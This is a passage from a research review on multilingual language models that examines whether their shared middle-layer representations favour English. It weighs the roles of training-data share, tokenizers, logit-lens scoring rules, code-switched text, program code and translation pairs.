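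Even the best-matched pairs of models have this problem. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) treats Llama-2 7B and Baichuan2-7B as matched because they have the same size and architecture. The Chinese share of Baichuan2's training text isn't known, so the paper assumes about 55% and repeats the analysis with 40% and 70%. At 40%, Chinese might not be the most common language in that text. To vary the share alone, researchers have to train the models themselves.

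### Five languages in four proportions

Harrasse and colleagues did this with their small models of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They set English at 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. Their main models have 12 layers and learned from 3.55 billion tokens of web text each, which gives these amounts:

| English share | Share of each other language | English tokens | Tokens in each other language | Ratio |
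|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.7 billion | 710 million | 1 to 1 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.8 billion | 444 million | 4 to 1 |
| 70% | 7.5% | 2.5 billion | 266 million | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 3.2 billion | 89 million | 36 to 1 |

A fifth 12-layer model was trained on no English, with each of the other four languages making up 25% of its data. The researchers also trained four smaller models, with 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, on simple children's stories translated into all five languages.

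Every model uses the same tokenizer, which the researchers trained on equal amounts of the five languages. English therefore has the same tokens whether it makes up 20% or 90% of a model's training data. However, the tokenizer still splits Arabic words into more pieces than English ones.

The range of proportions is narrower than it looks. When English makes up 90% of the training data, it is 36 times as common as each of the other languages, whereas in Llama 2's corpus it was about 690 times as common as Chinese.

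### How the multilingual score works

Harrasse and colleagues compared the models internally by using cross-layer transcoders, as in their fine-tuning comparison, to break each model's computation down into features. The transcoders imitate the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each position separately. They have 24,576 features per layer, of which only about ten are active at a time. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it.

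The researchers trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, so that English wouldn't get more features just because it made up more of the training text. They stopped training once the transcoders' estimates explained more than 70% of the variance, so the features may miss up to 30% of what the feed-forward parts do.

The researchers then measured how multilingual each feature is. They took 600,000 short sequences, divided equally among the five languages, and counted how many sequences in each language activated the feature. If p_ℓ is the fraction of those sequences that are in language ℓ, the score is

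H = −(Σ p_ℓ ln p_ℓ) / ln 5

The score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language and 1 for a feature that responds equally to all five. If 60% of the sequences that activate a feature are in French and 10% are in each of the other four languages, French contributes −0.6 × ln 0.6 = 0.31 to the sum. The other four contribute 0.23 each, or 0.92 together. Dividing the total of 1.23 by ln 5 (1.61) gives a score of 0.76.

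The score would also be 0.76 if the 60% were in English or Arabic, because it measures how evenly languages share a feature, not which language the feature favours. A feature can also score fairly high while strongly favouring one language. A feature split evenly between two languages scores only 0.43, even though it favours neither over the other.

### A shared middle in every mixture

In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English showed the same rise and fall, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

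Some of the rise probably reflects vocabulary more than meaning. Many features in the first few layers respond to a single token, and a token that occurs only in Arabic text can only produce an Arabic feature. The fall in the late layers needs a different explanation, and these layers seem to help choose the output language. When the researchers switched off one language's late features and added another's, the correct word in the second language rose in the model's ranking, though making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

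The 4-layer models didn't show the pattern, as their scores were similar at every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop distinct middle layers that languages share. But these models were also trained on children's stories instead of web text, so size may not be the only reason.

The researchers call the shared space a fundamental architectural property. Their results are good evidence that it can form without English or any other majority language, but they would need to compare different architectures to show that the architecture is responsible. The text itself may contribute. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took separate models, each trained on just one of nine languages, and measured how similarly two models arrange the same set of sentences. Models for different languages became more similar as the training text grew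 from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while similarity on mismatched sentences stayed near zero. Shared parameters and a dominant language can't explain this similarity, because the models had neither.

Harrasse and colleagues also traced which features contributed to particular predictions. For a sentence listing the four seasons, the middle layers of the 20% model used features shared among all five languages. For prepositions, the models relied mostly on features specific to one language, whatever the mixture. Schut and colleagues found a similar difference between meaning-bearing and grammatical words in much larger models. For some predictions, the 90% model had no group of English features in its late layers, so even this model may not always use English before it writes another language.

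The mixture had a clearer effect on a question about opposites. The 90% model failed when asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", and in Arabic it lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. The group appeared in Arabic when English made up 50% of the text and Arabic 12.5%. Adding these features to the 90% model's hidden state produced the right answer. The test covered only one pair of words, and the researchers grouped the features by hand and tried many strengths for the intervention. Still, the result suggests that a model needs a certain amount of text in a language before it can make full use of the shared features in that language.

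### Overlap with English

The evidence on whether the shared space moves closer to English comes from a different measurement. Harrasse and colleagues made a list of frequently active features for each language, then calculated what percentage of one language's features also appeared on another's list:

| Average overlap | 20% English | 90% English |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages with English | 77% | 84% |
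| Other languages with each other | 89% | About the same as with English |

They conclude that English acts as a point of convergence as its share grows. The rise from 77% to 84% is in the direction we would expect if corpus share matters. But if English were an anchor, the other languages should overlap more with English than with each other, and they don't, even at 90% English. In that model, French and German overlap by 78% and Chinese and Arabic by 87%, while pairs that include English fall in between, at 83% to 84%.

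The starting point, the 20% model, is also odd because English overlaps with the other four languages 12 points less than they do with each other, even though all five have equal shares of the corpus. The source of the text might explain this. The English text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the rest came from FineWeb2, so the English text probably differed from the rest in subject matter and quality.

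A more serious problem is that these percentages don't fit the published definition. Under that definition, a feature belongs to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, so the overlaps should be close to zero. The researchers must have calculated the figures some other way, and it is unclear what the rise to 84% measures.

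Harrasse and colleagues also observed that dominant languages had fewer high-frequency features of their own than other languages did, a result that doesn't depend on the overlaps. Tang and colleagues found the same for neurons in Llama 2. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English becomes the default output language, so the model needs fewer features to select it. The finding fits a special role for English in the late layers, but it doesn't show that representations in the middle layers are close to English.

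### Whether a space forms and where it lies

A shared space formed in all five 12-layer models, so it doesn't seem to depend on how much of the training data is English, at least within this range. As in the tests by Wu and colleagues, which language the space lies near is a separate question. The answer is still unknown, because the multilingual score treats all languages alike and the overlap figures are unreliable.

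Harrasse and colleagues have released all nine models, but nobody seems to have applied the logit lens to their middle layers to see how the decoded language changes with the training mixture. If corpus share determines the anchor, the middle layers should decode to more English in the 90% model than in the 50% model during translation from French to Arabic. In the model without English, they should not consistently favour any of the four languages.

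A negative result would be hard to interpret at this scale. The largest of the nine models has about 177 million parameters, roughly half of them in the table of token vectors. A larger model might develop an anchor where these don't. Four proportions are also too few to distinguish a gradual increase from a threshold. The researchers varied only the share of English, so their results can't show whether a Chinese or Arabic majority would have the same effect.

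### Majorities other than English

Schäfer and colleagues tried majorities in both directions, though only with English and French. They compared the rare language's perplexity in a mixture with that of a model trained on the same amount of the rare language alone:

| Mixture | Rare language | Perplexity when trained alone | Perplexity in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% English, 10% French | French | 34.1 | 31.9 |
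| 10% English, 90% French | English | 48.4 | 43.5 |

These models had separate vocabularies for the two languages. A French majority helped English at least as much as an English majority helped French. So English doesn't appear to have an advantage as a source of transfer here, although perplexity can't show which language the middle layers resemble.

With two copies of English, Schäfer and colleagues did find that the input vectors of equivalent tokens became steadily more similar as the split became more unequal. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.02 at 50/50 to 0.28 at 90/10. The corpus-share view predicts this kind of gradual increase, but similarity again can't show whether the rare copy moved towards the common one.

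Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, came closer to the design needed for real languages. They trained models with 110 million parameters on English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia text, and made each language in turn 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the mixture. They measured only how well the models did on tests, averaged over the three languages:

| Majority language | Best share for that language | Average score |
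|---|---|---|
| None | 33% each | 46.23 |
| English | 80% | 46.51 |
| Dutch | 60% | 46.67 |
| Chinese | 60% | 46.33 |

The differences are tiny, and Hwang and colleagues ran each mixture only once, so the ranking could be due to chance. Applying the logit lens to these models would show whether the anchor changes with the majority language. However, the researchers trained a new tokenizer for each mixture, so a language with a larger share of the text also had more of the vocabulary. If Dutch words led in the middle layers of the Dutch-majority models, it wouldn't be clear whether the text or the tokenizer was the cause.

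### Adding a second language to a fixed amount of English

In a mixture of fixed size, raising the share of one language also reduces the amount of text in the others. *Double Trouble* kept the amount of English constant. It trained 40 models with 310 million parameters and the same tokenizer and design. The bilingual models alternated between English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. Each was trained for 1,500 steps on English, about 49 million tokens, and 1,500 steps on the other language.

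The method measures how far the second language moves a concept such as "wedding dress" between red and white. It draws a line between the vectors for the two colours and finds where the concept falls along it. After aligning two models on 3,000 common words, it averages the difference in position over 1,000 other concepts. It then subtracts the average difference between English-only models that started from different random numbers. Any remaining difference may be an effect of the second language.

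| What the two models have in common | English-only model | Difference between English-only models | Extra difference, same English documents | Extra difference, separate English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | 2.26 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | 3.20 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The extra difference was largest in the middle layers on average and was already present after 500 steps. Words for ordinary physical things, such as body parts, shifted about as much as words for culturally loaded concepts, or more.

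The effect is small compared with chance variation. When the models had the same amount of English, the second language added 7% to 8% to the usual difference between two English-only models. *Double Trouble* trained one model per bilingual condition, so it can't show how much each language's result would vary between runs.

Each comparison also has another possible explanation. English-only models differ more from each other after longer training, and their average difference rises from 2.26 to 3.20. In the first comparison, the bilingual model trained twice as long as the English-only one, which might account for the extra 0.16 to 0.18. In the second, both models trained for the same length of time, but the bilingual one saw half as much English. A useful control would be a bilingual model whose second language is a clone of English. If the clone caused an equally large shift, the shift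 couldn't come from the way another language organises meanings.

If the effect is real, English isn't a fixed framework to which a second language is simply added, at least when the two have equal shares of the training data. The measurement doesn't show whether English concepts moved closer to their French or Chinese counterparts. It also can't show the effect of share, because every bilingual model had the same split. Researchers could use the method to test the anchor view by varying the split and comparing each bilingual model with monolingual models in both languages. If that view is right, English concepts should move less from their monolingual positions as English's share rises, and the other language's concepts should move more.

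### The missing curve

No experiment so far has measured how strongly a language leads in the middle layers as its share of the training data increases from a small minority to a large majority. Existing studies have trained enough models to test this, but they measured other things. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) reports more than 300 training runs with two, three or five languages in many proportions, and measured how much the languages benefit from each other. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* varied English from 0% to 100%, and measured loss and task performance.

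For two main languages, say English and Chinese, the missing curve could be written as follows. Let s be English's share of the text in those two languages, and let d again be the log ratio of the English word's probability to the other word's in the middle layers, averaged over prompts that contain neither language. A simple model is

d = a + k ln(s / (1 − s))

Here k is the effect of share, and a is again English's general advantage. At equal shares the logarithm is zero, so d equals a. If only share matters, a is zero and k is positive. If share has no effect, k is zero and the curve is flat.

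Suppose that d is 2 when English makes up 90% of the text and −1 when it makes up 10% (invented numbers). Then a is 0.5 and k is about 0.68. English would take the lead once it reached about 32% of the text, well short of a majority. Training models at several intermediate shares would test whether the formula fits or whether there is a threshold.

Experiments that vary the share of English need to keep the tokenizer the same. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each, changing only the tokenizer and keeping equal shares in all the bilingual models. The tokenizer affected how similar the models' representations of translations were in the early and middle layers. If the tokenizer changed along with the mixture, researchers could therefore mistake its effect for the effect of the share of English.

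The choice of test languages can also affect the result. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for directions in hidden states that control grammatical features, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. A direction found in one language often worked in others, and worked better the more similar the languages' grammars were. Languages that resembled many of the others acted as hubs. A Spanish-majority model tested on Italian and Portuguese might therefore seem to have a Spanish anchor only because the three languages are similar. Testing on less closely related languages would reduce this risk, as would training a second set of models with a different majority language.

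Researchers would also need at least two kinds of probe, since Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens and the Gaussian probe seldom agree on the leading language. They would also need several runs at each share of English to tell a real change from random variation.

The extreme end of the curve would be the hardest to measure. At Llama 2's ratio of 690 English tokens to each Chinese token, a training set of 3.55 billion tokens would contain about 5 million tokens of Chinese, probably too few for a model to learn the language well. A set of 100 billion tokens, the largest budget in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, would contain about 145 million, which is more than each minority language had in the 90% English model of Harrasse and colleagues.

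## How the tokenizer affects which language appears

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the strings of characters that occur most often in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, the vocabulary contains many whole English words, and the tokenizer splits many words in other languages into pieces. The logit lens can only show tokens in the vocabulary, so a model may seem to use English internally partly because English words are easier to read out.

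### Whole words, pieces and bytes

Wendler and colleagues counted how many of their test words were single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. These are the figures for the copying task:

| Language | Test words | Single tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 132 | 132 | 100% |
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

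The researchers chose only Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so the Chinese figure is not evidence about Chinese words in general.

If a character isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into bytes, the units computers use to store text. Most Chinese characters take three bytes each. When Zhong and colleagues had models translate *préparation* into 准备, the correct first token was 0xE5, the first of the three bytes in 准. The same byte begins 4,096 different characters, many of which Japanese also uses. Finding 0xE5 in a middle layer is therefore much less informative than finding "prepar", and doesn't show what the word means or whether it is Chinese or Japanese.

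A simple model suggests that pieces are also harder for a middle layer to produce. Suppose that a token begins k equally common words with unrelated meanings, which the model represents as perpendicular vectors m₁ to m_k of length 1. Because training pulls the token's row in the unembedding matrix towards all of them, the row points towards their average:

W = (m₁ + … + m_k) / √k

Dividing by √k gives the row a length of 1. The token's score for a hidden state that represents only the first meaning is

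W · m₁ = 1 / √k

A token that stands for one whole word scores 1, while a token that begins 100 words scores 0.1. Giving every row the same length is a reasonable simplification, since Wendler and colleagues found that row lengths in Llama 2 70B average 1.52, with a standard deviation of only 0.23.

In this simplified model, a hidden state that represents "preparation" without favouring any language would decode to English, because English has the more specific token. The Chinese word could appear only after later layers had added information about how to spell it. Real hidden states are more complicated, but the model shows how the vocabulary could cause a hidden state to decode to English even if the representation isn't specific to English.

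### Three ways to score a word

Researchers have to decide how to score words that the tokenizer splits. The simplest method is to use the probability of the word's first token. Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, so the score for "flower" includes "f", "fl", "flow" and the whole word. For 花, they added the probability of its first byte to that of the whole character. Bayazit and colleagues used the same sum on prompts with known answers. Zhong and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities of all the word's tokens.

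These rules can disagree about the same hidden state. In an invented example, the English word is one token with probability 0.30, and the other language's word is two tokens with probabilities 0.50 and then 0.40. Shorter tokens that could also begin these words have a total probability of 0.05 for English and 0.10 for the other language.

| Rule | English | Other language | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
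| First token | 0.30 | 0.50 | Other |
| Sum of all valid first tokens | 0.35 | 0.60 | Other |
| Product over the whole word | 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | English |

Which result is more accurate depends on what else could follow the other language's first token. The second token has a probability of 0.40, so other continuations share the remaining 0.60. The product rule underestimates the other language's probability if these continuations are synonyms or different endings in that language, while the first-token rule overestimates it if they are English words that begin the same way.

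Adding up the probabilities of all valid first tokens makes the score depend less on how the word is split. But it also counts probability that belongs to unrelated words, since a token such as "f" begins thousands of them. Trinley and colleagues also added up synonyms, which can favor languages with more synonyms in the word list. Their threshold of 0.1 could also hide a language whose probability is spread over several tokens.

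Taking the square root of a two-token score could correct the product rule for length, but it would overcorrect when the second token is almost certain. In the invented case, it would raise the other language's score from 0.20 to 0.45 and put it back in the lead. But a word whose tokens have probabilities of 0.20 and 1 would also score 0.45, even though the layer gave its first token only 0.20.

### Feeding in the first token

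When Zhong and colleagues apply the product rule, they add the correct first token to the prompt before they score the second. The product is the probability that the model would write the whole word if it always took its output from that layer. But only the first factor shows what the layer favoured before the prompt contained any of the answer. The second mainly shows how well the layer can finish the word once it has been given the first token.

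Scoring a word in parts can help a language that the model would not have chosen. Suppose the prompt calls for Chinese and the researchers want to score a Japanese word. They add the word's first token to the prompt, and the model may then give the rest of the word a high probability, even if it would almost never have started it. The score multiplies the two probabilities, so the low probability of the first token still limits the total, but the probability of the rest is no longer evidence about the model's choice of language.

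The effect can also go the other way. Completing a character from its bytes is a spelling task, which a model may work out only in its last layers. A middle layer might then give the second byte a low probability even though the final layer gives it a probability near 1. If so, the product rule would lower the scores of split words most in the middle layers, where researchers look for a latent language. Plotting the first factor separately would show the size of this effect.

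*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* uses the same approach to rank possible answers to a question. Tokenization can affect this ranking even within one language, because an answer with more tokens has more factors that can lower its score.

### Words and characters that languages share

Even whole words don't always identify a language. Wendler and colleagues filtered out the French *photographier*, for example, because it begins with the same token as "photograph". This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the words in which French most resembles English, so the results can't show whether the model treats those words differently.

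Bayazit and colleagues kept words that start with the same token in more than one language. If "photo" has a probability of 0.6 and all other valid first tokens have a probability of 0, English and French both score 0.6. After the researchers rescale the scores to add up to 1, English gets half the total, even if the model is about to write French. Some of the English they found on prompts with French or Spanish answers may therefore come from shared first tokens. This is less likely to explain the English on prompts with Arabic or Chinese answers, because those languages use different scripts.

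English and French also overlap in the word list of Zhong and colleagues. Some entries differ only by an accent, such as "prepar", which counts as English, and "prépar", which counts as French. "Prepar" also begins the Spanish *preparación* and the Italian *preparazione*, but it counts as English in this experiment because Spanish and Italian are not among the candidate languages.

Chinese and Japanese words that share a first character cause a similar problem. If a tokenizer splits the Japanese 音楽 ("music") and the Chinese 音乐 into characters, the first-token rule gives both languages the same score, but the product rule can give them different scores. Suppose 音 has a probability of 0.6, and the next character is 楽 with probability 0.3 or 乐 with probability 0.7. Japanese then scores 0.18 and Chinese 0.42.

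Zhong and colleagues left out words such as 学生 ("student"), which are written the same way in Japanese and Chinese. No scoring rule could assign these words to one language. Jinnai identified Japanese in written reasoning by looking for hiragana, a script Chinese doesn't use. This works for whole sentences but not for single words such as 音楽 ("music"), which contain no hiragana.

### A tokenizer trained on equal data

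One might expect a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language to remove these differences. The five-language tokenizer that Harrasse and colleagues built in this way has 119,547 tokens. They used byte-pair encoding, which starts with small units and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often. The result still suited English better than Arabic:

| Measure | Arabic | English |
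|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between tokens and meaningful word parts (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Tokens with no meaning of their own | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer splits "reading" into "read", which has a meaning, and "ing", which has a grammatical function. It splits the Arabic for "the radar", *al-radar*, into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*. The first piece combines the word for "the" with the first letter of "radar", and the other two mean nothing.

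When the models trained with this tokenizer processed Arabic text, layers 0 to 3 used much of their computation to reassemble words the tokenizer had split. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connections were between the input tokens and the features that helped produce the answer (r = −0.82). This correlation can't show that splitting weakened the connections, because languages with more splitting also differ in other ways.

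In their main text, Harrasse and colleagues attribute the problem to a tokenizer biased towards English. In their appendix, they argue instead that the tokenizer divides the vocabulary fairly and that the structure of Arabic words causes the problem. As evidence, they give ratios ranging from 0.96 for French to 1.06 for Arabic. They describe these as tokens per word, but that can't be right if Arabic has 1.97 tokens per word. The ratios probably compare the shared tokenizer with a separate one for each language. If so, an Arabic-only tokenizer would split Arabic words almost as much, and giving Arabic more of the vocabulary would not help much.

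Even in the model trained on equal shares of all five languages, features related to the correct answer were more active for English prompts than for prompts in other languages. Arabic text still activated the shared features in layers 5 and 6, despite the extra processing in the early layers, so the English advantage doesn't mean that the model represented Arabic meanings in English. Harrasse and colleagues tested only one tokenizer, so their results can't show how much a different one would change.

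### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

The most direct test would train models on the same text with different tokenizers, then compare their latent languages. No one seems to have published such an experiment, but two recent studies have trained suitable models.

von Rad and colleagues gave all their tokenizers a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens but built them from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. The more languages a tokenizer covers, the less room it has for each. To see how this affected the models, the researchers checked how often a sentence's hidden state was closer to that of its translation than to that of any other sentence. In the English–German models, which have 16 layers, the success rate first reached 90% at these layers:

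| Languages used to build the tokenizer | First layer with 90% success |
|---|---|
| 419 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 |

Most of the improvement was in layers 0 to 8, because the success rate in later layers was already high with every tokenizer. More vocabulary didn't always help. For Chinese, the results were worse with the two-language tokenizer than with the five-language one.

The researchers also used the logit lens on factual questions, such as one about the capital of France. The correct answer appeared in earlier layers with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one. In research on latent language, a comparison at layer 8 could therefore make a language seem absent if its words are harder to read out there but easy at layer 11.

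These results don't show which language the models used internally. "Paris", for instance, is spelled the same in English, French and German. Since the models are public, researchers could apply the logit lens to the English–Arabic ones and compare English and Arabic words at each layer. If the vocabulary causes much of the English that the logit lens shows, English should lead by more with the 419-language tokenizer. However, when a tokenizer splits Arabic into more pieces, less Arabic text fits into a fixed number of training tokens, so the models' amounts of Arabic training text would not be quite equal.

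In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The models in the main comparison had 1.27 billion parameters and the same design, training corpus and token budget. The tokenizer affected how well the models predicted text in all 31 languages. The effect tended to be larger for languages with less training text, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between a language's share of the corpus and how much its results varied. A poor tokenizer may therefore do the most harm to languages that are already rare in the training text.

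Giving rare languages more weight when building the tokenizer did not solve this. Both weighting all languages equally and giving the rarest the most weight made predictions in rare languages worse, so dividing the vocabulary more evenly doesn't necessarily improve it.

Four of Meister and colleagues' tokenizers would be especially useful for studying latent language: one built from English alone, one from six languages, one from 21 and one from all 31. If vocabulary is the main reason English appears in the middle layers, English should appear much more strongly with the English-only tokenizer than with the others. If English leads by a similar amount with all four, the main reason must be something else.

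The tokenizer can also affect how similarly a model represents different languages without changing how well it performs. When von Rad and colleagues added English to a model's training, the effect on its predictions in the other language was almost the same with every tokenizer. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) found that aligning the vocabularies of different languages made their representations more similar after continued pretraining, but benchmark results stayed comparable.

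### How much of the English reading tokenization explains

Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because English also leads when neither word is split. Wendler and colleagues found this in Llama 2's translations into Chinese, and Wu and colleagues found it in Llama-3 on ordinary Chinese text.

However, two single tokens may not be equally easy to read out. The character 花 means "flower" but can also mean "to spend", and it is part of many longer words. The English token "flower" is more specific. In the simple model above, a token with four unrelated meanings would score half as much as a token with one. Part of English's lead could therefore come from the vocabulary even in these comparisons.

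Chinese and Estonian both rose early in the copying results. Wendler and colleagues suspect that Chinese did so because its words were single tokens. But only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, so something other than the number of tokens must have contributed to Estonian's early rise.

Stronger evidence comes from cases where the latent language changes but the tokenizer doesn't. In the translation experiments with LLM-jp-3, the English and Japanese words for each concept had the same tokens in every test, but Japanese was more probable when the source language was Chinese than when it was French. The vocabulary might give one language a constant advantage, but that can't explain why the advantage changed with the source language. Further training can also change which language appears, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to translate into English.

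Results from Jinnai's models suggest that changes of this kind can occur mostly in the late layers. CAT-Thinking came from the Japanese Swallow model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which normally leave the tokenizer unchanged. On English science questions, its preference for non-English tokens, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.44 higher than Swallow's in the last six layers and 0.10 lower in the middle layers.

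Tokenization probably makes English look stronger and last longer in the middle layers, especially when the other language's words are split into many pieces. It could also determine which language leads when the two are close, as in the invented scoring example. But English's large lead over single-token Chinese words in Llama 2 is hard to explain by tokenization alone.

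## What favours English apart from its share of the corpus

Besides tokenization, English can have other advantages even in a corpus where it has no more text than other languages. English words occur in other languages' web pages and in program code, and many translations are to or from English. English text may be cleaner or cover more subjects. Developers may generate training data from English originals, or train a finished base model mainly on English instructions and reasoning. Most research on these factors has measured how well models perform or how similarly they represent translations, so there is little evidence on whether these factors change the latent language.

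### English words in other languages' pages

Corpus shares usually come from labelling whole documents, so a Chinese page about software counts as Chinese even if it is full of English product names. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often documents mix the two languages in two high-quality web corpora. About 51% of the Chinese documents contained some English, while only 0.4% of the English documents contained Chinese. Most of the English in the Chinese documents was single words and names, such as "Microsoft", used in place of a Chinese word.

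When the next word of a Chinese sentence is "Microsoft", training pushes a hidden state built from Chinese text towards an English row of the unembedding matrix. The same happens in Japanese, French and Arabic. If English and nine other languages had equal amounts of text, but 5% of the tokens in the other nine were English (invented numbers), English's true share would be 14.5% instead of 10%. That is a small advantage in frequency. English would also be the only language that the model regularly has to predict from text in all the others, which might matter more.

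Wang and colleagues tested the effect of documents that mix English and Chinese by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese ones. They replaced every mixed document with an unmixed one in one version of the data, and replaced the same number of unmixed documents in a control version.

| Chinese results | Control | No mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
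| Perplexity | 40.5 | 66.0 |
| Alignment with English (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Average accuracy on two tests | 37.9% | 32.8% |

The alignment score measures how often the hidden states match a sentence to its own translation. Some of the rise in perplexity may come from the test text, Chinese Wikipedia, which probably contains English names, but that can't easily explain the fall in alignment. The researchers didn't decode the middle layers, so the effect on latent language is unknown.

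Text that mixes languages can have a lasting effect on a model. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) trained small models on text that switched between English, Dutch and Chinese. The models' hidden states for a sentence and its translation became more similar, and stayed similar when training moved on to unmixed documents. A model might therefore keep an English bias from mixed text seen early in training, but this experiment measured only the similarity between languages, not bias towards English.

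### English in program code

Code adds English to a corpus even when the programmers speak another language. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) found that, in a sample of 62,500 software repositories, the share of comments in languages other than English rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 11.9% in 2025. But variable and function names stayed mostly English.

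For code, the logit lens provides at least some evidence. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied it to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models translated between seven programming languages. From about the middle of the model, English words and programming keywords became more probable than the correct next token, which overtook them in the last layers. When CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, for example, its intermediate layers decoded to words such as "range", "until" and "interval". None of these words is a keyword in Java or Rust, and Rust's syntax for a range is two dots.

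The result shows that English appears internally when these models process code, but not that training on code makes English appear when they process French or Chinese. Both models were already trained mainly on English, since CodeLlama started from Llama 2, and Kargaran and colleagues didn't vary the training data. Their method also gives English words an advantage, because many of the correct tokens were symbols or variable names, which their word lists didn't cover.

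### Translation pairs

Web pages often contain a text and its translation, and a model that reads one after the other has to predict, for example, English words from French ones. If most translations are to or from English, English is linked directly to every other language, while Finnish and Korean are linked to each other mainly through English.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) made the first large count of such accidental translations, using the 780 billion training tokens of Google's PaLM model. They used a language tagger to find bilingual passages and a sentence encoder to match sentences with the same meaning. They found that 1.4% of the passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair, with over 30 million pairs in total across 44 languages.

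These figures are sometimes hard to interpret as evidence about English, because the researchers looked only for pairs that included it and left out the 946 possible pairs among the other 44 languages. The number of pairs for each language also closely followed the amount of text in that language (r = 0.94), so researchers can't separate the effect of pairs from the effect of text volume just by comparing languages within a corpus like this one.

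Removing the pairs lowered translation scores into English by 7.4 BLEU points in a 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM, for languages with plenty of text. At 8 billion parameters, the loss was about 2 to 3 points in several of the tests. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, went further and also examined hidden states. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish, with and without the 2% or so of documents that contained both languages:

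| Measure | All documents | No bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average translation score (BLEU) | 22.3 | 9.8 |
| German output when translating into German | 86.6% | 43.6% |
| Sentences matched to their translation, layer 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Words matched to their translation, layer 12 | 68.7% | 55.1% |

When the model failed to write German, it mostly wrote English. Restoring only the documents with real translations, which were 14% of those removed, raised the average translation score to 20.2, while restoring the ones that merely mixed languages raised it to 12.4.

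The contrast between words and sentences matters for latent language because most logit-lens experiments use single words. If models learn from translations that *fleur* means "flower", a model trained without translations should decode *fleur* to "flower" less often, even if it still represents whole French and English sentences similarly. Shao and colleagues did not test this.

Adding translations seems to have less effect than removing them. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 80% English and 20% Finnish, with translated pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. By the end of training, the share of translated pairs had almost no effect on how similarly the models represented the two languages, though the pairs may have helped the representations become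 similar sooner. The web text may also have contained accidental translations, so even the 0% model may have seen some. Unlike that study, the OpenSeal experiment on further pretraining decoded the middle layers, but its version with translations also saw more English.

Shao and colleagues found that sentence alignment persisted without bilingual documents, but Wang and colleagues found that it dropped sharply. This could be because Chinese made up only 1% of the corpus in Wang's study and shares few tokens with English. In Shao's study, French, German and Spanish each made up half of their corpus, and they use the same alphabet as English. Bilingual documents may matter most for languages that are rare in the corpus and written in another script.

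The separately trained models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* suggest what those links could do. They arrange sentences in similar ways, but the arrangements point in different directions. To match them, researchers have to find a rotation W such that

X W ≈ Y

where X contains one model's hidden states for a set of sentences and Y contains the other model's states for their translations. A single multilingual model has to bring its languages into the same orientation during training. Shared words and translations could help it do this, and if most of them involve English, the other languages may end up oriented towards English. On this explanation, which is untested, a shared space would form without translations, but they would affect which language it is closest to.

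### The quality and range of English text

A token of English might also influence the model more than a token of another language. If the English text is cleaner, it gives more consistent training signals, and if it covers more subjects, the model will learn some concepts mainly from English.

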